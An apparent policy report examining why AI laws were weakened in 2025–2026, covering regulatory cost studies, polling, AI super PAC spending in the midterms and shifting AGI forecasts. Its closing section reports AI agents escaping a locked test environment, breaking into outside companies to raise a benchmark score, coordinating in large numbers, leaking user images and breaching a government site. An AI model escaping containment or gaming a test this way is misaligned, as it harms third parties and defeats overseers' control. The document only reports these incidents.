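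A study of apps found larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, fewer new apps also means fewer successful ones. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

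The main weakness is the lack of a separate comparison group. The GDPR affected almost every app in the store, so Janssen and colleagues had to compare the same market before and after the law. Any other change to the store in 2018 could have caused part of the fall. The long-run estimate also depends on their model and leaves out the value of better privacy.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng made a better comparison in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), between European companies and similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. The European companies reduced their stored data by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, which was equivalent to a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

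Those records come from one provider, so a company that moved its data to its own servers would appear to be storing less. Some of the American companies also served Europeans and had to obey the GDPR, which would make the measured effect too small. Storing less personal data was one of the law's aims, so the 26 percent reduction is partly a sign that the law worked.

The three studies together provide strong evidence that digital regulation has economic costs. These costs fell most heavily on new companies and those that relied on data, and the high-risk rules could have a similar effect on small suppliers of AI. But a fall in investment or data use is not the same as a loss of competitiveness, and none of the studies shows that the GDPR caused Europe to fall behind the United States in technology.

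### Bradford's "false choice"

Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argues that regulation is a minor cause of Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she points to four larger ones:

- European capital markets are smaller and more divided, so growing companies struggle to raise large sums.
- Harsher bankruptcy laws make it riskier to start a company that will probably fail.
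- The United States has been better at attracting skilled immigrants, who have founded or staffed many of its technology companies.
- A European start-up that expands abroad meets new languages and national laws, while an American one begins with a huge home market.

The investment figures support her argument about capital. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.7 percent of output in the United States and 0.2 percent in the EU, according to NBER. That difference is around $80 billion a year for an economy of about $16 trillion, the EU's size in 2018. The $1.6 billion in investment that the GDPR may have deterred is a fiftieth of that gap. Even if the AI Act deterred ten times as much, repealing it would leave most of the gap in place.

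The history also supports Bradford's argument, since Google, Amazon and Facebook became giants long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. But lighter rules may have helped the American companies in their early years. The EU has had a data protection law since 1995, and in 1996 the United States gave websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post.

Regulation is also connected to some of Bradford's other causes. Part of the fragmentation she describes is 27 sets of national rules, which a single EU law can replace. If the AI Act prevented member states from writing their own conflicting AI laws, it could make expansion cheaper even though it added duties. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2026), an announcement of a panel discussion, lists regulation, fragmented services, limited finance and rigid labour markets as factors that could reduce Europe's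 gains from AI. This position is more cautious than Bradford's, but it also gives little reason to think that cutting AI rules alone would help much.

### Evidence from environmental regulation

Economists have studied pollution rules for much longer than digital ones. In a 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

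Abiri cites this review to argue that regulation need not slow innovation. He also cites a 1995 article in which Porter and van der Linde argued that well-designed rules can prompt inventions that more than repay the cost of complying. The review only partly supports this, because Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that pollution rules encourage cleaner technology but that the gains generally don't cover the regulated companies' costs. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received large public subsidies, so they are weak evidence for what rules achieve on their own.

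Pollution rules usually apply where a factory stands, so a company can avoid them by building its next factory elsewhere. The AI Act is harder to avoid because it applies where a company sells. The small relocation effects found in environmental research are therefore reassuring for the EU, as long as its market remains too valuable to abandon.

The studies are less reassuring for American states. Michael Greenstone's 2002 study of the Clean Air Act found that counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to counties with looser rules, so the country as a whole lost fewer. Colorado's hiring rules could also push jobs to states with looser rules.

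Governments can also reduce the burden by helping companies comply. One way is through regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that sandboxes in finance have been associated with higher venture investment, but notes that there is little research. The AI Act's sandboxes may attract less interest because a company that completes one gets neither relaxed rules nor a legal presumption of compliance.

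### Why frontier-model rules are different

The GDPR hurt small and new companies most, and frontier-model rules mostly don't apply to them. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, notes that only 12 developers, seven of them American and one European, have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The direct cost of these rules to European developers is therefore roughly the cost to one company.

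That cost is also small compared with the cost of building a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest requirements then under discussion would add between 0.07 and 1.34 percent to the total investment in a large model. The Future Society campaigns for strong rules, and it made the estimate before the EU agreed the final text. But even if the true cost were three times the upper figure, it would be only about 4 percent of the investment.

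Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than complying with disclosure rules. Suppose a developer invests $100 million in a model and expects it to earn $50 million a month. If compliance costs 1.34 percent of the investment, the developer would spend $1.34 million, less than the model would earn in a day. A review that delayed the release by a month would cost about 37 times as much. The economic effect of a frontier-model law thus depends mainly on whether developers have to wait for permission. SB 53 requires disclosure but not prior approval, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a release.

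Nagrath worries more about fines, because the EU calculates the maximum from a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025 but expected only about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of revenue, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of its AI revenue. A fine that large is a serious deterrent if a company can't tell what the law requires. But it isn't a cost of complying with the rules, and Nagrath doesn't estimate how likely it is.

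Nagrath also argues that the Act helps China, since Chinese chatbots have only 0.03 percent of European traffic and their makers have little to comply with there. American chatbots have more than 95 percent, so American companies pay more to comply because they earn more in Europe. A Chinese developer that won European customers would have to follow the same rules. The Act would affect the race between the United States and China only if it took a noticeable share of American research budgets or slowed American releases everywhere, and compliance costs of around 1 percent are too small to noticeably reduce research budgets.

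A dozen developers are too few for researchers to repeat the kind of study that Demirer and colleagues did on thousands of companies. Researchers could instead record how long each new model takes to reach Europe after its American release, and check whether the delay grew once the EU's duties began. A longer delay would still be hard to interpret, because a company can also hold back a product in Europe over privacy or competition law, or to put pressure on regulators.

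### Why weak evidence can still move lawmakers

The Commission proposed to delay its own law while acknowledging that it had no reliable figures for its cost. Part of the reason may be that regulation is easier to change than the other causes of slow growth. The EU amended the AI Act in eight months, while joining up 27 capital markets or rewriting national bankruptcy laws would take many years and provoke opposition in every member state, so a minister could fully agree with Bradford and still start with the AI rules.

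Flawed estimates also continue to circulate after they are challenged. CEPS published its objection to the €31 billion estimate in 2021, but The Parliament Magazine's article, which cites sources from 2025, still used the figure in its headline. A precise total is easier to repeat than to correct, because the correction requires explaining which AI systems count as high-risk.

Ministers also hear more about individual companies than about averages. If a rule costs the economy very little but would ruin one start-up, its founder can describe the loss to a parliamentary committee. An applicant whom the rule protected from rejection by biased software doesn't know to speak up. Evidence that the average cost is low won't answer the founder, but paying for a small supplier's first assessment might. At the Commission's figure of €17,500 per system, that would cost a government less than a junior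 official's salary.

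## Polls, framing experiments and the 2026 US elections

American polls from 2026 suggest that voters would not reward governments for cutting AI rules to stay competitive, and so would not add to the pressure that companies put on AI safety laws. Most respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and more of them cared about keeping it under human control than about competing with China. But very few named AI as the issue that mattered most to their vote, so a politician who weakens an AI law may not lose many votes.

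### What Americans told pollsters

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four percent answered too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also thought the pace was too fast.

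Opinion had looked much the same in February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos and AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, yet the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly barely changed. But the comparison is loose because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose.

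AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers. About half gave it to innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

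Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, came closer to asking respondents to choose between safety and speed. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A report on the poll by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, gives the sample as 1,202 people, of whom 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.

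The 86 percent who favored safety over speed were answering a question that didn't mention China, jobs or any particular law. Some of them might answer differently if they heard that a rule would give China a year's lead or cause a local employer to leave. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In mid-September, after company leaders called for a slowdown, President Trump argued for racing ahead, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts this with a poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI. That figure partly reflects opinions of Trump in general, so it is a poor measure of how voters respond to the race argument.

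These answers also bear on the forecast explanation, because a missed AGI date would do little to calm a fear of scammers and hackers, who can already use AI. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

The growing gap between liberals and conservatives may be a bigger problem for the durability of AI safety laws. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives fell from 45 to 44 percent. If AI safety becomes one party's cause, its laws will be more vulnerable to the kind of partisan repeal that Ragusa and Birkhead studied.

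### How low AI ranks

Very few voters name AI when pollsters let them name any issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 0.5 percent called AI or data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote, which put the subject joint nineteenth. The economy came first with 22 percent. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

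Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 percent did both. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue, at roughly 7 percent compared with 5 or 6 percent.

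This may be because people doubt that their vote can affect the outcome, give pollsters a dramatic answer that they don't act on, or see no difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

AI can still influence votes through issues that voters rank higher. Hashim and colleagues note that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, often alongside tax breaks. They also quote Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety group Public First, on the value of "stitching together intense voters". Small groups of single-issue voters have mattered in close races before, as with gun control and abortion.

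### European opinion and the expert Delphi study

Europeans have similarly mixed views about AI at work. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in February 2025, more than 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84 percent thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The survey took place before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so it can't show whether voters wanted the high-risk rules delayed.

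Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts more specific questions in *Governing rapid technological change*. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements about what a government should do. A conventional Delphi shows the experts one another's answers and asks them to reconsider, which tends to produce agreement. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most participants worked for EU institutions, universities, think tanks or campaign groups.

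In the second round, 80 percent of the panel disagreed that the EU should "continue to rely on industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, while 10 percent agreed and 10 percent were neutral. The panel also rated funding for enforcement as more important to keeping the law up to date than the Act's risk-based approach. A law can fail for lack of staff even if its text and start dates stay the same.

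The 80 percent represents only about sixteen people, and one respondent in that round came from industry. The statement also grouped very different arrangements. A respondent who accepted technical standards for hiring software but distrusted a voluntary code for chatbots had to give both a single score, though they could explain the difference in a comment.

Among the first-round panel, 46 percent thought EU regulation was unlikely to hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and workers elsewhere, while 19 percent thought it likely. These answers show that the rivalry argument was not widely accepted among specialists when the AI Act became law. The panel answered before Draghi published his report, so the results can't establish whether experts became more worried as the campaign against the rules grew.

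### What a framing experiment could add

To find out whether an argument changes minds, researchers need an experiment rather than an ordinary poll. They randomly give people different texts and then ask everyone the same question. To test the rivalry explanation, they could have half the sample read that strict rules might let China take the lead and the other half read that weak rules might let a dangerous model escape, then ask everyone whether their state should delay its frontier-model law. To test the forecast explanation, they could use two texts that are identical except for the forecast, which would be AGI by 2028 in one and by 2045 in the other.

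None of the poll results above comes from such an experiment, so they don't show whether warnings about China would win people over. If researchers split a poll of 1,200 people into two equal groups, they would have a good chance of detecting only differences of about eight percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 3,000 people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. Campaigners for frontier-model rules can therefore probably talk about catastrophe without undermining support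 for rules on AI in hiring.

But people can be concerned about AI without supporting a law, and reading a headline is not the same as watching a prediction fail. A better test would ask the same people about the same law before and after a well-known predicted date for AGI passes.

### What the AI groups raised and spent

The November 2026 midterm elections tested whether politicians had reason to fear the AI industry's money. Much of that money went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give directly to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

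Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and received no new donations in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his staff objected. The network finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These sums fall well short of the launch figure, which probably included pledges that donors never paid.

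Public First, the main network opposing Leading the Future, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Two newer safety groups joined it. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Anthropic's backing made the contest partly one between AI companies, so it is hard to describe as the industry against the public.

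*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than $21 million of it concerned Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

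### How their candidates fared

The table covers the New York primary and seven competitive November races. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Their totals for South Carolina differ, so the table gives both.

| Race | Leading the Future's network | Safety groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
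| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
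| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |

The candidate's party explains the results of the November races in the table better than the source of the money does. Democrats won all six of the races that had a Democratic candidate. Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and that winner was a Democrat. The safety groups' side won three of five, and both of its losing candidates were Republicans. Hashim (2026) goes further than these results in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, saying that safety groups "won big".

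The New York primary is just as hard to interpret as a verdict on AI regulation. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who co-authored an AI law, but the winner, Lasher, was not an opponent of that law. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The $8 million in advertising against Bores may still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, although Bores attracted nearly twice that amount in support.

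### What AI did and did not decide

Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures, and the margins support this. In October's New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, fewer than 1 percent of voters called AI or data centres their most important issue. Even if all of them had switched sides, the margin between two candidates would have moved by less than two points. Sataua gives results for five of the November races in the table, and the closest had a margin of 3.3 points.

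Others think AI mattered more to the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. These views are compatible with Hashim's if AI influenced voters by adding to their other concerns. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI increased worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy. A voter angry about electricity bills might blame a data centre and vote against the candidate who welcomed it, then tell a pollster that the economy mattered most.

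The clearest result came from ballot measures, where voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 cases, according to Stan. This is strong evidence that people will turn down investment if they dislike what comes with it, which a government afraid of losing business might not expect. It is weaker evidence of support for AI safety law, because a resident can oppose a noisy building that uses a lot of power without having an opinion about incident reporting.

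For federal law, the Democrats' victory probably matters more than the reasons for it. Hashim's early count gave them up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With that many seats, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. They also disagree among themselves about what an AI law should contain. The evidence Patashnik cited suggests that a law passed mostly with Democratic votes would be more likely to be repealed.

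### Why popular laws can still lose

Suppose a safety rule costs ten developers $5 million a year each and gives 250 million adults protection worth 40 cents a year each. The protection is worth $100 million a year, twice what the rule costs. But each developer has a reason to spend up to $5 million a year fighting the rule, while nobody would give up an evening to defend a benefit of 40 cents. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Polls count every supporter equally, however little that person would do to defend a law, so it can have 86 percent support but almost no political pressure behind it.

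Lobbyists also have an advantage in matters too small for voters to notice. Few people will hear that the Commission tried to stop requiring companies to list AI systems in a public register when the companies themselves judge those systems not to be high-risk. A legislator can vote for an "AI safety" law and also for an exemption that removes much of the law's effect.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, which shows that the industry can lose when a proposal is easy to understand and its opponents have organised. The vote is only a partial exception to Olson's argument, because those opponents had strong interests of their own. Frontier-model rules may now have some of the organised support they lacked, since Public First and the newer safety groups can reward legislators who defend the rules. That support depends on a few donors, including Anthropic, whose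 interests could change.

The vote came a month before Leading the Future launched, so it doesn't show how senators would have behaved under the threat of super PAC spending. That threat now looks weaker. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had seemed able to end careers in 2024. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's side won only 10 of 18 competitive races in 2026, and such groups get much of their influence in Congress from legislators' fear of them. A senator who watched Graham lose in South Carolina, where her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", may conclude that the industry's support can be a liability. But that liability mainly affects public votes, because companies can still ask privately for a narrower definition or a later start date, where their money is less likely to embarrass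 anyone.

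## Whether rollback followed changes in AGI forecasts

Americans' opinions of AI hardly changed during 2026, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive changed a great deal. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, and a series of new capabilities in 2026 led people to expect AGI sooner again. Colorado and the EU completed the two largest rollbacks of AI laws in mid-2026, during this second shift. If governments weakened AI laws mainly because AGI seemed further away, most rollbacks should have come in 2025.

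### How expectations moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, introduced the scenario by saying that its authors were "highly uncertain".

The group treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its members' medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance) were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's median as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when the scenario appeared, the end of 2029 by August and December 2030 by January 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026.

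Several newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, which is a different measure. The gap between mid-2027 and December 2030 is about three and a half years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half since the scenario came out. Some articles also implied that the group had been confident about 2027. A forecast can therefore seem to the public to have failed before its date arrives, even if the forecasters never made the claim attributed to them.

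OpenAI's GPT-5, released in early August 2025, did more to change the mood. It fell short of many people's expectations, and Fortune (2025) described an industry suddenly reluctant to talk about AGI. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a larger model, and that policymakers would "no doubt pick up on" the story of a slowdown.

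Outside experts had never expected AGI as soon as the companies did. In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first results of a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof of one of these problems in September 2026, two days after the company said it had built an "automated research intern".

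The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80 percent likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than 50 percent.

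The institute had not put the same AGI question to the panel before, so these dates don't show how opinion was changing. But it had asked twice about AI's overall impact by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the expected impact rose over nine months, more for superforecasters than for experts. On one measure, much of the progress that both groups expected by the end of 2026 had happened before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability took a person about an hour and a half, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a figure of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

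### The two series side by side

| Period | Expectations of AGI | Steps that weakened AI rules or sought to | Steps that strengthened or protected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Later: Kokotajlo moves from 2027 to 2028 | Trump revokes Biden's order and issues Order 14179 | – |
| April–June 2025 | Sooner: "AI 2027" appears | House passes the ten-year moratorium | – |
| July–September 2025 | Later: GPT-5 disappoints; Kokotajlo moves to the end of 2029 | Colorado postpones its act | Senate removes the moratorium; California enacts SB 53 |
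| October–December 2025 | Later: Kokotajlo moves to 2030, Lifland to 2035 | Commission proposes the Omnibus; Trump issues Order 14365 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| January–March 2026 | Slightly later: Kokotajlo moves to December 2030 | Council and Parliament back the EU delay; South Korea suspends fines | – |
| April–June 2026 | Sooner: Mythos; AI Futures Project brings its dates forward | Colorado replaces its act; Parliament and Council adopt the Omnibus | Trump orders a voluntary testing scheme; export controls on Fable 5; Connecticut's act |
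| July–September 2026 | Sooner: OpenAI's research intern and Millennium Prize proof | Omnibus takes effect | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| October–early December 2026 | Still short: Amodei describes AI passing human ability in one field after another | None enacted | California sues OpenAI |

The table includes Kokotajlo and Lifland because they published dated median forecasts often enough to show each change. They expected AGI much sooner than the expert panel did, so the table uses their forecasts to show whether expected dates moved earlier or later, not when experts in general expected AGI. It includes GPT-5 because officials reacted to it, and "AI 2027" because it made an early date famous, although Kokotajlo's own median did not change that month. The AI Futures Project published its latest listed revision on April 2, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos.

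The table's legal events exclude speeches, company promises and start dates that a legislature had set years earlier. This rules out the White House accord of September 2026. The table includes the June 2026 order on testing, which binds federal agencies but not developers, and the moratorium, because a chamber of Congress passed it. A different selection would change some rows, but it would be hard to choose one in which governments stopped weakening laws once AGI was forecast to arrive sooner.

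### Who used missed predictions against regulation

Days after GPT-5's release, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to 9 August, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. Sacks said the pessimists had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become godlike, but that companies had instead kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

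No well-known forecast date for AGI had passed when they said this, and "AI 2027" had been published four months earlier. Close competition between models is also weak evidence of whether one will pull ahead once AI can do AI research, since nobody claimed that it could already do so in August 2025. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change".

Sacks's post did not mention any law, and much of it was about competition. He thought five strong American companies would help the country "win the AI race". Three months later he was leading the effort to override state AI laws through the defense bill, and Order 14365 followed in December. Sacks may have pushed harder because he thought AGI was distant. But neither the order nor the stated reasons for the Omnibus and Colorado's retreat relied on a missed forecast.

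Sacks's later arguments suggest that his position did not depend on the missed forecast. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could lose America the race. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, he portrayed the panic as a political ploy by the big developers and suggested that an Anthropic resignation that helped set it off was "orchestrated". Expected AGI timelines lengthened and then shortened over those thirteen months, but he opposed strict rules throughout.

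### Whether rollback needed longer timelines

Some rollbacks coincided with lengthening forecasts, as would be expected if longer forecasts had led to rollback. Colorado postponed its act in the same month that GPT-5 was released, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland were both moving their AGI forecasts later.

Both efforts started earlier. Colorado's leaders promised to revise their act in June 2024. European executives asked for a pause in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, and the standards had missed their April deadline. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was still 2027, and the House passed its moratorium weeks after "AI 2027" appeared. Governments had therefore begun loosening rules when forecasts still put AGI only a few years away.

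The loss of faith in AGI did not stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even though it should have hurt frontier-model rules most. Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after GPT-5's release, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, when confidence was near its lowest. Lobbying had weakened both bills.

Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, more than two months after Mythos. The timing is not strong evidence that rollback doesn't depend on failed forecasts, because both institutions had settled their positions in March, before Mythos. They wanted to allow time for standards and guidance, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). By June, rejecting the deal would have let the high-risk rules start on 2 August without the standards. Colorado's replacement law also followed a draft from before Mythos.

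Parliament's votes show some loss of enthusiasm along the way. The third column gives abstentions as a share of the members who took part.

| Vote | For, against, abstained | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, 26 March | 569, 45, 23 | 4% |
| Committees on the final deal, 2 June | 93, 4, 15 | 13% |
| Parliament on the final deal, 16 June | 423, 57, 174 | 27% |

The March figures come from the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act: delayed application, ban on nudifier apps*, and the committee figures come from Agence Europe. Alarm about Mythos could have caused some of the abstentions, but changes made to the text during negotiation explain them at least as well. The most visible change took machinery out of the Act's main system.

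Momentum helps explain why the EU continued the rollback, but not why it began. Momentum can also help safety laws survive. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already under way when GPT-5 disappointed people, so their survival is weaker evidence than the dates alone suggest. A member of Parliament alarmed by a model that could hack banks also had no particular reason to want hiring software checked sooner. The Omnibus shows that a government can weaken an AI law while AGI seems to be getting closer, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a frontier-model law.

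### The June order on testing

The White House's response to Mythos is more informative because officials were making a new decision about frontier models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but refused, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Geo News, 2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

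That version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

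A visible capability moved the White House towards oversight, and fear of losing the lead over China helped to keep that oversight voluntary. According to an assessment in CPO Magazine, the order widened the national-security audience for testing but added no legal authority, since Google, Microsoft and xAI already had voluntary testing agreements with the government. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to force Fable 5 off the public market. It was reluctant to bind developers, but evidently would do so when officials thought a particular model was dangerous.

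### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of agents had coordinated on a message board. OpenAI's Sam Altman later called it the most severe incident the company had seen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the disclosure in a series that began with Mythos.

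News also came out in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Madison Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

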